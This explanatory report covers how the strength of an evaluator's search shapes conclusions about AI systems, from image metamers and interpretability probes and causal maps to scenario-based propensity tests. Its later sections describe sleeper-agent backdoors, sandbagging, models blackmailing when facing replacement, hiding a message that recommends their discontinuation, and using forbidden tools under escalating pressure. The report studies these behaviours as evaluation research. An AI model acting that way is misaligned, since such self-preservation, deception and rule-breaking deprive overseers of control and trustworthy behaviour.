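People recognized metamers much more often when they came from networks that had been made robust by adversarial training. In this training, the developer repeatedly makes small changes to the training images that push the network towards a wrong answer, and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Even with adversarial training, metamers from late layers remained harder to recognize than ordinary photographs in every network tested. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

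Other networks also mostly failed to recognize metamers from the standard networks' late layers, and their accuracy predicted human accuracy well. Much of the mismatch with people therefore seems to come from quirks of individual networks.

### Same network, different objective

Other researchers had reconstructed images from late layers of standard networks and got pictures with recognizable content, which suggested that those layers were fairly human-like after all. Nanda and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to R. They compared three choices:

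- No regularizer, so R is zero, as in the work of Feather and colleagues.
- A "human-leaning" regularizer, which favours images that look natural or meaningful.
- An adversarial regularizer, their own proposal, which rewards images for looking unlike the target.

The choice of regularizer can change which image the search finds. Suppose an image has ten pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The target is all white, and the search starts from an image that is all mid-grey. The model's representation depends on only some of the pixels, and the search has to turn those white to get a match. The other pixels stay grey without a regularizer, turn white with a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, and turn black with a reward for distance from the target. A viewer then uses the sum of squared pixel differences to decide whether the result is closer to the target or to the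 starting image.

| Pixels the model depends on | No regularizer | Smoothness penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Starting image | Target | Starting image |
| 6 | Target | Target | Starting image |
| 8 | Target | Target | Target |

Every model passes under the objective with the smoothness penalty, even the model that depends on only three pixels. The other two objectives give different verdicts on the model that depends on six. Search length does not explain these results, because every search runs to completion.

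The real experiment used metamers made without a regularizer. People chose the target over the starting noise 99.5 percent of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet50, a common image network, and 5.3 percent of the time for a standard one. Only three people rated each set of images. The spread that Nanda and colleagues report implies that two of the three never chose the target for the standard network and the third chose it 16 percent of the time.

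The 99.5 percent figure is consistent with the finding that robust networks still fall short, because the task here is easier than naming the object in a metamer. A viewer only has to judge that the metamer looks more like a photograph than like static.

To compare many networks under all three objectives, Nanda and colleagues replaced the human viewers with LPIPS, a program that uses the layers of an image network to estimate how different two images look to people. The table gives the share of metamers that were closer to the target than to the noise by this measure, averaged over four versions of LPIPS. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and CIFAR10 is a collection of very small pictures in ten classes.

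| Training images | Network | No regularizer | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18, robust | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16, robust | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| CIFAR10 | InceptionV3, robust | 23% | 65% | 3% |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121, robust | 83% | 86% | 1% |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18, standard | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16, standard | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | InceptionV3, standard | 0% | 22% | 0% |
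| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121, standard | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18, robust | 42% | 47% | 0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50, robust | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ImageNet | VGG16, robust | 56% | 56% | 11% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18, standard | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50, standard | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ImageNet | VGG16, standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The human-leaning objective raised most scores, with the largest gains where scores had been low. The adversarial objective brought 12 of the 14 networks to 3 percent or less. The other two, both robust ImageNet networks, scored 14 and 11 percent, but fell to 3.5 and 4.5 percent when the search started from fainter noise.

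### Why the human-leaning scores are too generous

Nanda and colleagues tried several human-leaning methods. For the one in the table, they did not add a penalty at all. They required the match to survive random changes in the image's colour, size and angle. They picked this method because it produced the best-looking images, which builds a favourable result into the choice of test. (Some tools for reading a network's internals have a similar weakness, because they can find a desired structure in almost any network.)

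The human-leaning objective also favours natural-looking images, whatever the target is. The search failed to reproduce targets that were images of noise, because the method suppresses the fine grain that noise consists of. People could still match metamers generated without a regularizer to noise targets fairly often. For the robust ResNet50, they did so 71 percent of the time with one type of noise and 94 percent with another.

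Feather and colleagues avoided regularizers that make images look natural, because an image that looks natural due to the regularizer isn't evidence about the network. As a check, they did add a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard AlexNet network and tested the resulting metamers on human viewers. Viewers recognized more metamers with the penalty than without it, but still fewer than they recognized from an adversarially trained AlexNet. So an objective that favors natural-looking images can make a network seem closer to human perception than it is, without hiding the whole difference between a standard network and a robust one.

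### Which objective is best for ranking

Nanda and colleagues recommend using no regularizer to compare models. The adversarial objective gives nearly every network the same score, and the human-leaning one adds its own bias. The recommendation works well on the four robust CIFAR10 networks, whose scores range from 0 to 83 percent without a regularizer, compared with 41 to 86 percent under the human-leaning objective and 0 to 3 percent under the adversarial one.

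It works less well for the standard networks, because all seven score zero. This is a floor effect, where a test is too hard to separate the weaker candidates. It also hides a real difference between the two VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR10. Both score about zero without a regularizer, but under the human-leaning objective the robust one scores 41 percent and the standard one 22 percent. Human judgments of the regularizer-free metamers supported that order, with people choosing the target 39 percent of the time for the robust network and 0.2 percent for the standard one. So part of the floor came from LPIPS, which didn't detect a likeness that people often noticed.

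At the other end, people chose the target for all three robust ImageNet networks between 93 and 99.5 percent of the time, a ceiling effect that leaves little room to tell the networks apart. Nanda and colleagues therefore gave people a harder task, matching each metamer to one of three similar photographs. This widened the range of scores to between 88 and 97 percent, and the order stayed the same, with ResNet50 first. LPIPS, however, put VGG16 first. It is good at separating robust networks from standard ones, but a poor guide to small differences between robust networks.

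The LPIPS scores are also noisy. Without a regularizer, the robust InceptionV3 scored 23 percent in one of the paper's experiments and 54 percent in another, so a difference of 20 or 30 points between two networks in the table may mean very little.

### "No regularizer" is also a choice

Even with R set to zero, the search favours some metamers over others. A network usually has an enormous number of metamers for each target, and the search returns only one. It starts from noise and stops once the activations match, so it tends to return a metamer that has kept much of the noise, as in the ten-pixel example. The viewer then has to choose between the target and that same noise, which means the search starts at the unfavourable answer.

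Nanda and colleagues report that the starting image generally made little difference, but the starting images they describe were all random noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly, and though they see no reason why this would favour some networks over others, they can't rule it out. Nobody has a method for drawing a typical metamer, so a score of zero without a regularizer does not mean that all of a network's metamers look like noise. The results with the human-leaning regularizer show that many standard networks also have metamers that look less like noise.

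The right objective depends on the claim being tested. The adversarial objective is the quickest way to show that a network confuses some image with a photograph that looks nothing like it. None of the three objectives measures how often this happens in ordinary use, where hardly any images are visual noise. A human-leaning search does stay closer to ordinary images.

Security depends on the worst case. Suppose a website blocks any picture whose activations match those of a banned photograph. Someone who wants to sabotage the site could use the adversarial objective to find harmless-looking pictures that it would block. This attack could work even if metamers made some other way looked like the banned photograph.

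The adversarial column is a flawed measure of the worst case, though, because the search was designed to maximize LPIPS distance from the target and the results were then scored with LPIPS. LPIPS is built from a neural network, so it may have blind spots, and a search that exploited them would get a low score for an image that people still found similar to the target. People rated only the regularizer-free images. The adversarial examples that Nanda and colleagues print look nothing like their targets, so the effect is real, but "close to zero" is an estimate from LPIPS, not from human viewers.

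An evaluator who needs to rank networks by their worst case could increase the adversarial pressure in steps and record where each network fails. AISI does something similar when it times how long its experts take to break a system, because every system eventually breaks. The evaluator could also fix how close the match must be and measure how far the image can get from the target.

Some systems could pass even a strong adversarial search. If a representation kept every pixel, only the target itself would match it, so the search would find no other image. Feather and colleagues point out that such a system would also pass their test, even though it recognizes nothing. Late layers are vulnerable because they discard information, and recognition requires them to discard some. It is still unknown whether they can discard only information that people also ignore.

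### Newer searches

Work from 2025 and 2026 has changed other parts of the objective, such as which networks the image must match and what it must move away from.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for images that match a target in several networks at once. When they used four standard convolutional networks, metamers from late layers became recognizable again. The networks that served as judges recognized about 42 percent of these metamers on average, compared with less than 20 percent in most earlier experiments. This fits the finding about quirks, because an image that must match the target in four networks cannot exploit the quirks of one. In the ten-pixel example, three models that each depend on three different pixels would all fail alone without a regularizer, but together they fix nine of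 the ten pixels and pass easily. The better result therefore describes what the networks have in common and does not make any of them more human-like.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) search for images that preserve only the response of a single unit, such as the one for "cup", while moving the representation at some earlier stage as far as possible from that of a reference image. The search needs no access to the network's weights. It repeatedly varies images by trial and error and keeps the variants that do best on both goals.

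With this objective, people recognized the robust ResNet50's images far better than the standard one's when the search pushed the raw pixels away from the reference. When it pushed the deeper layers instead, the robust network's images became harder to recognize and the standard network's became easier, so the gap narrowed. An evaluator who looked only at pixels would conclude that adversarial training had gone most of the way to human-like vision, but the deep-layer results support that conclusion much less.

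These results come with reservations. The generator that made the images was trained on natural pictures, which pulls its output towards natural images, much as a human-leaning regularizer does. The match was also loose. In a test on the robust network, the unit's response fell by 34 percent on average. In a version of the experiment that used a different form of adversarial training and networks as judges, the images did not become harder to recognize with depth.

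Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used 80 image networks from 15 families to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures. They then made 9,000 metamers, each designed to preserve the predictions of one family, and tested them on all the others. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images, the average error was 0.09 within the family that produced the metamer and 0.41 in other families. The result for two families often depended on which one made the images and which one judged them. Any study that uses networks in place of human viewers, including that of Lukas and colleagues, might therefore have produced a different ranking with a different set of judges.

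### Searches aimed at people

All these tests measure whether people share a network's invariances. The reverse test checks whether the network shares people's invariances, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a system that keeps every pixel passes the first kind of test perfectly but fails the reverse test completely, because it registers every change that people overlook.

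In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) searched for human metamers directly. They altered a reference image step by step, asked people after each step whether they could tell the difference, and used the answers to choose the next image. A robust ResNet50 supplied the directions of change. People were less sensitive to changes in features from the network's early layers than to changes in features from its late layers. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network is less human-like in its early layers, whereas Feather and colleagues found the worst mismatch in the late ones. Both can be right if early layers keep nearly everything in an image, which makes their metamers easy to recognize, but also register details that people miss. Kamao and colleagues explored only three types of change per layer, and the comparison between layers depends on how they scaled the changes in each.

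A search can also try to make people misperceive an image. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs in ways designed to fool a group of image networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and the alterations shifted their choices towards the wrong one. The same alterations did not have this effect when they were turned upside down before being added, so the errors were not simply due to a degraded picture. The short exposure limits what can be concluded, since people with time to look usually identify the photograph correctly. In a 2023 follow-up without the brief exposure, Veerabadran and colleagues still found a small bias when they asked people which of two altered pictures looked more like, for example, a cat.

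Robust networks are better tools for designing subtle image changes that affect human perception. Tausani and colleagues cite two studies that used them this way. The changes designed by Gaziv and colleagues made people worse at recognizing objects, while those designed by Talbot and colleagues made people better at it. Whether human vision appeared fragile or improvable depended on which effect the search was looking for.

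No one has searched for human failures as thoroughly as for network failures. An evaluator can calculate exactly how each pixel affects a network and adjust an image thousands of times. With people, the evaluator has to reuse alterations designed on networks or learn from a few hundred answers. So the near-zero scores under the adversarial objective do not show that networks are worse than people in the worst case, because nobody knows what people would score in an equally strong search.

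Feather and colleagues consider whether each person also has private invariances, which could make strange metamers normal for any recognition system. They doubt that this fully explains the networks' metamers, because changes in training and design removed many of the networks' private invariances, so a recognition system does not need so many. This is good evidence that networks can improve, but it doesn't show how many private invariances people have. A fairer comparison would test each network only with images designed on other networks, because nearly all the images people have been tested with were also designed on systems other than themselves.

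## The power of the reading tool: probes and causal maps

Evaluators can also read a model's activations directly to find out whether it carries certain information or works through particular steps. The strength of this search depends mainly on how flexible the reading tool is. Evaluators miss things that are there if the tool isn't flexible enough, but a tool that is too flexible can lead them to find signs of deception in a harmless network, or an honest procedure in a network that doesn't follow one.

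To train a probe, an evaluator collects inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. The evaluator then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe predicts the labels from the activations, and tests it on inputs left out of the training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, distinguishes two common types of probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer probe first passes the activations through one or more layers of its own, so it can combine them in more complicated ways.

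An invented network with two activations shows what can go wrong with each type of reading tool. The first activation is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is +1 if the network's reply affirms the statement and −1 if the reply denies it.

| Statement | Reply | Activations | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Affirms | +1, +1 | No |
| True | Denies | +1, −1 | Yes |
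| False | Affirms | −1, +1 | Yes |
| False | Denies | −1, −1 | No |

A linear probe for false replies can get at most three of the four cases right. Whatever its weights, its average total is the same for the two false replies as for the two true ones, so no threshold separates them. An evaluator who uses this probe may conclude that the network has no information about whether its replies are false. A multilayer probe can get all four cases right, which may lead an evaluator to conclude that the network represents its own lies. But the probe may be comparing two activations that the network itself never compares.

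### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "adjective" or "plural noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so if "river" was assigned "adjective", it counted as an adjective everywhere. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

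selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that scores 90 percent on the real task and 50 percent on the control task has a selectivity of 40 points. A probe that scores 92 and 88 percent has a selectivity of only 4 points. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network because the probe can memorize almost anything.

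Hewitt and Liang found differences nearly as large in practice. They also tested probes on the harder task of finding the word each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe on this task was bilinear, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
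| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The large multilayer probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one at predicting parts of speech, but 21.5 points less selective. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, usually did not help. The multilayer probe was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear one at predicting grammatical links. Hewitt and Liang think that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so the most selective probe is not always the best choice.

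Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer of a network looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. The probe scored 96.3 percent on a version of the network whose context-processing layers were untrained, so by accuracy alone, training those layers added less than one percentage point.

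### Does the control task measure only the probe?

Accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, repeated a control task on a copy of the language model GPT-2 with randomly reset weights. With the same kinds of probe, accuracy on the control task fell from 70 to 46 percent for the multilayer probe and from 49 to 36 percent for the linear probe. A network that makes words easy to recognize will lower the selectivity of any probe that can memorize.

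Li and colleagues tested a third tool, a trained prefix placed before the input so that GPT-2 itself gave the answer. It had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 20 points, compared with 24 for the multilayer probe and 41 for the linear one. But it did best on the random network, where a lower score is better. The prefix scored only 13 percent on the real task, about the same as always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe scored 48 percent and the linear probe 39 percent. Both checks are reasonable, but Li and colleagues trust the random-network one more, though they concede that a trained prefix could also learn some of the task.

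*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) recommends that evaluators report accuracy for probes at many levels of complexity instead of choosing a single probe. One measure of complexity is the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions in the activations that the probe uses. Another is how well a probe can memorize shuffled labels. The paper plots only the probes that no other probe beats on both simplicity and accuracy, which form a curve called a Pareto frontier.

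Two networks' accuracy curves can cross as probes become more complex, so the network that appears to encode a property better can depend on the probe. For example, the simplest probes might score 60 percent on network A and 70 percent on network B, while the most complex ones score 95 and 85 percent. An evaluator who published only one of these comparisons would hide the disagreement.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that choosing a probe by accuracy alone or simplicity alone leads to absurd results. A network's activations usually contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so the most accurate probe mainly measures how well someone can solve the task from the text. With the simplest probes, a code that only identifies each word looked better than the representations of Google's language model BERT, and randomly generated representations usually did too.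 This was partly because the word alone is often enough to determine the answer in the tasks used. When the task was to work out the structure of the whole sentence, BERT did much better than representations that ignore context.

The curve does not show how complex a probe can be before its success stops counting as evidence about the network. Some researchers combine accuracy and complexity into one number, the length of the shortest description of the labels given the activations. Pimentel and colleagues object that this number depends on prior assumptions about which probes are simple.

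### From carrying information to using it

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, and the rest of the network may ignore it. Amnesic probing tests whether the network uses the information by deleting it. If h is the list of activations and w is the list of a linear probe's weights, the evaluator replaces h with:

h′ = h − (h·w ÷ ‖w‖²) × w

Here h·w is the probe's weighted sum and ‖w‖ is the length of w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), and the probe can no longer read anything from it. The evaluator then runs the remaining layers on h′. If the model's behaviour changes, it probably used the information, although the deletion may also have damaged something else. Barez and colleagues warn that if the behaviour doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer.

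Causal abstraction extends this idea from one piece of information to a whole algorithm. The evaluator proposes a series of steps by which the network might reach its answers, then looks for a map that links each step to a part of the network. To test the map, the evaluator swaps activations between runs and checks whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts.

A common test case is a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for a match, then compares the results. For the input A A B C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The evaluator runs the network on A A B C, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair with those from a run on D E F F, where the first pair doesn't match.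 If the network follows the algorithm, it should now treat neither pair as matching and change its answer to "yes". The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

The result of a step may be spread across many neurons. The evaluator therefore uses a reversible function to turn a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers, swaps some of those, and converts the list back. A computer searches for the function that makes the most swaps come out as predicted. The most restricted kind of function leaves individual neurons as they are. A linear function can also rotate the activations, so that a step can correspond to a combination of neurons. A non-linear function can itself be a neural network, as long as it is reversible.

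### The non-linear representation dilemma

If the map can be as complex as the evaluator likes, this test becomes almost meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any neural network that together meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
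- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task, which means that without any swaps it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

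The theorem covers swaps that use values produced by real inputs, which are the swaps evaluators normally make. It holds, roughly, because an unrestricted map can act as an enormous lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the inputs involved in a swap, look up the algorithm's answer and set the activations so that the later layers produce it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

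A randomly initialized network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Sutter and colleagues tested such networks experimentally. In one task, a model reads that Anna and Ben go to a shop and Ben gives a bag to someone, and must name Anna as the recipient. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the answer. With a non-linear map, swap accuracy reached 100 percent on untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training. The largest began to learn it only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted this model almost perfectly throughout training.

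On the task with four objects, a complex map reached a swap accuracy of more than 80 percent on a small untrained network. The choice of map also affected conclusions about trained networks. With linear maps, the algorithm fitted the first layers much better than the third, which suggested that the network compared pairs in its early layers. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted every layer almost equally well.

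The experiments also show that a search can miss a map that exists. One algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the answer from there, stayed near 50 percent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the activations do seem to contain the first object. In the task with names, the non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names, because they had learned something about those particular names rather than a general procedure.

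### Remedies and a defence of restricted maps

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They suggest allowing only linear maps if an evaluator has reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise the evaluator has to weigh accuracy against complexity, as with probes. They also recommend testing whether a map still works on new kinds of input.

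Their own results give some support to linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task with names, the linear map's swap accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the complex map fitted the model from the start. They admit they can't turn this into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

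Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer a fuller defence in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Geiger and Icard helped develop the search for maps that Sutter and colleagues criticize. All three accept the theorem, and even that any successful map shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such map explains the network's behaviour.

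In their view, a good explanation should predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. A child who solves the four-object task by comparing the two relations should also solve it when the objects are arrows instead of faces. Explaining the child's success by a lookup table for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that. A map that follows how the network itself stores information is more likely to hold for new inputs or after further training.

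Geiger and colleagues think that linear maps often meet this standard, since later layers can easily read linear information. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), in which linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task. They know of no large pretrained language model that stores a step of an algorithm non-linearly, although small recurrent networks sometimes do. They expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

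With this defence, an evaluator can test the choice of map by fitting the map on some inputs and using it to predict the model's behaviour on others. The test is weakest for deception, because the most informative inputs would be ones where an honest model and a deceptive one behave differently, and an evaluator who had such inputs might not need the map.

### Dead salmon and randomized networks

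In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. It found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models has similar problems, and proposes that evaluators run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. If B is the number of these null models:

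p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

If 3 of 99 null models match or beat the real network, p = (1 + 3) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.04. If the real network were no different from the randomized ones, a p-value this low would occur at most 4 percent of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 4 percent probability that the network lacks the property. The number of null models also limits how low p can go. With 20, p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real network beats them all.

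The paper applies this test to three claims about trained models, with 100 randomized networks each time:

- **Whether a film review is positive or negative.** Linear probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on randomized networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes on BERT beat the randomized networks only in the middle layers. The other layers still carry information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.
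- **Where places are on a map.** The researchers kept the small language model's initial word representations and randomized the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to 38 percent by the end, while the trained layers slightly improved it. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly ahead.

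Compared with guessing, all three results would have looked like strong evidence that the model had learned something. Only the third shows a clear gain from training in the final layers, and most of the information was already present before those layers.

An evaluator who searches many layers can still repeat the salmon mistake. With 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the 5 percent by 12, but p can fall that low only with at least 239 null models. Another method needs fewer null models. The evaluator picks the best layer in each null model too and compares the real model's best result with theirs, so that all the models get the same search.

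*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a randomized network is a weak test. It shows that training made a difference, but several incompatible explanations may still fit. In the paper's example, two internal switches, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either switch is on. An explanation that mentions only A gets every ordinary output right, as does one that mentions only B. To tell them apart, the evaluator can force A on while the input is off. The output comes on, which the B-only explanation can't predict. Forcing B on rules out the A-only explanation in the same way.

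So it matters how an evaluator strengthens this kind of search. A more flexible map allows more explanations to fit, including false ones, while more varied interventions can only reduce the number that fit perfectly.

### Verdicts on deception and hidden knowledge

A flexible probe can make a harmless model look dangerous. In the example of the two activations, the multilayer probe detects "lying" in a network that may never compare the truth with its reply. The same problem affects Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment, which relies on probes to determine what a system knows. Without a limit on the probe's flexibility, a system would count as knowing almost anything that someone could work out from its input. A model that had only read a chemistry question might count as knowing the answer, so a wrong answer would look deliberate.

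A weak probe, by contrast, can miss knowledge that the network stores in a more complicated form. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it a misuse of probes to infer from low accuracy that a property is absent.

With causal maps, a strong search can be falsely reassuring. Suppose an evaluator proposes an honest algorithm for a model's answers and finds a non-linear map with a swap accuracy of 100 percent. A deceptive algorithm that gives the same answers to every test question would also have a perfect map, as long as the theorem's other conditions hold. The perfect score therefore doesn't favour honesty over deception. The score would be better evidence of honesty if the map were linear, worked on new kinds of question, and fitted much better than the same type of map did on randomized networks.

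Simple probes have had one striking success in detecting hidden behaviour. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt. They gave a model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by the answer "yes" or "no", and used the average difference between its activations in the two cases as a probe. They built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Yet for a random pair of inputs, one with the trigger and one without, the probe gave the input with the trigger a higher score more than 99 percent of the time.

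The probe's success is weak evidence that it detected anything like an intention to do harm. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that the trigger changed the activations so much that many different directions would have separated the two groups. Deception that researchers did not plant may change the activations less. Even in AISI's sandbagging game, where the deception was planted, probes failed to detect one of the two sandbagging models.

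Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety or alignment from probe results, but they approve of probes as an early warning. A warning system needs low rates of misses and false alarms on the kinds of deception that occur in use, but it doesn't need to explain why a model behaves as it does. A test on planted triggers measures those error rates only for planted triggers.

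## Searching for scenarios in which a model misbehaves

Evaluators can also give a model a task and an opportunity to misbehave, then watch what it does. Unlike in red-teaming, nobody asks the model for anything harmful. Evaluators are testing its propensity to cause harm on its own initiative, and they search over scenarios by varying the model's task, what it learns about its situation and who seems to be watching.

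Many researchers write these scenarios by hand. Lynch and colleagues (2025), for example, found that models would resort to blackmail when they faced replacement. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 simulated work settings built at AISI. In one, the model selects messages for a chief executive and can leave out one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can misfile a security alert about AI. As often happens with new scenarios, the first versions typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. Each revision is another attempt in a search, even if nobody counts it.

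### Raising the pressure

A more systematic way to strengthen the search is to put the model under increasing pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios about hacking, self-replication, biology and chemistry. The model has two simulated tools for its task. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain what harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the model can finish the task only by breaking the rules.

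The model then receives up to 12 messages, each more insistent than the last. They concern one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or the model's own replacement. The first messages come from automated systems and the last from top executives. The model has up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 more after each one.

score = scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool at any point ÷ all scenarios

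The table gives scores for six of the 12 models and the average for all 12. For the last column, the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings about it.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
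| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but their scores are 66 points apart under full pressure, so only the stronger search distinguished them. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name then brought the models' scores closer together again. It nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score, which suggests that the model had been reacting to the tool's name more than to its consequences. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99 percent of scenarios that the forbidden tool was not allowed, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the failures.

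The rise from the first column to the second reflects more opportunities to misbehave as well as more pressure. Suppose each model's chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 levels were independent and equal to its chance without pressure. GPT-4o would then reach 1 − (1 − 0.047)^13, or 46.5 percent, close to its actual score of 46.1 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash would reach only 39 percent, about half its actual score, and Claude Sonnet 4 would reach 38 percent, three times its actual score. The calculation is rough, since a model that has refused once in a conversation may be more likely to refuse again. Still, repetition alone could explain GPT-4o's rise but not Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

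More than 90 percent of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after one of the messages, which is some evidence that they matter. But a neutral reminder to finish the task might have had a similar effect. Comparing the messages with 12 neutral reminders would settle this.

The test also continues after a refusal. If a model gives up on the task, the simulation moves to the next level and sends another message. GPT-4o gave up at 52 percent of levels, more than any other model, but a scenario still counted against it if it gave in later. This is a reasonable way to measure how much pressure a model can withstand, but a poor way to estimate how often it would misbehave for an employer who accepts a refusal.

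### Investigator models

Researchers can also train a model to do the searching. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an "investigator" to write prompts that make another model, the target, behave in a specified way. The training maximizes:

objective = average log-probability of the behaviour + β₁ × variety of the prompts + β₂ × naturalness of the prompts

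Naturalness is the average log-probability the target assigns to the prompts, so gibberish scores badly. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the weights of variety and naturalness. Without the variety term, the investigator tended to settle on telling the target to repeat a given sentence, which works but reveals little.

The researchers train the investigator in three stages. First, they collect the target's responses to ordinary prompts and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the response. Then they reinforce the prompts that make the desired behaviour more likely. Finally, they repeat the second stage several times, each time penalizing strategies the investigator has already found.

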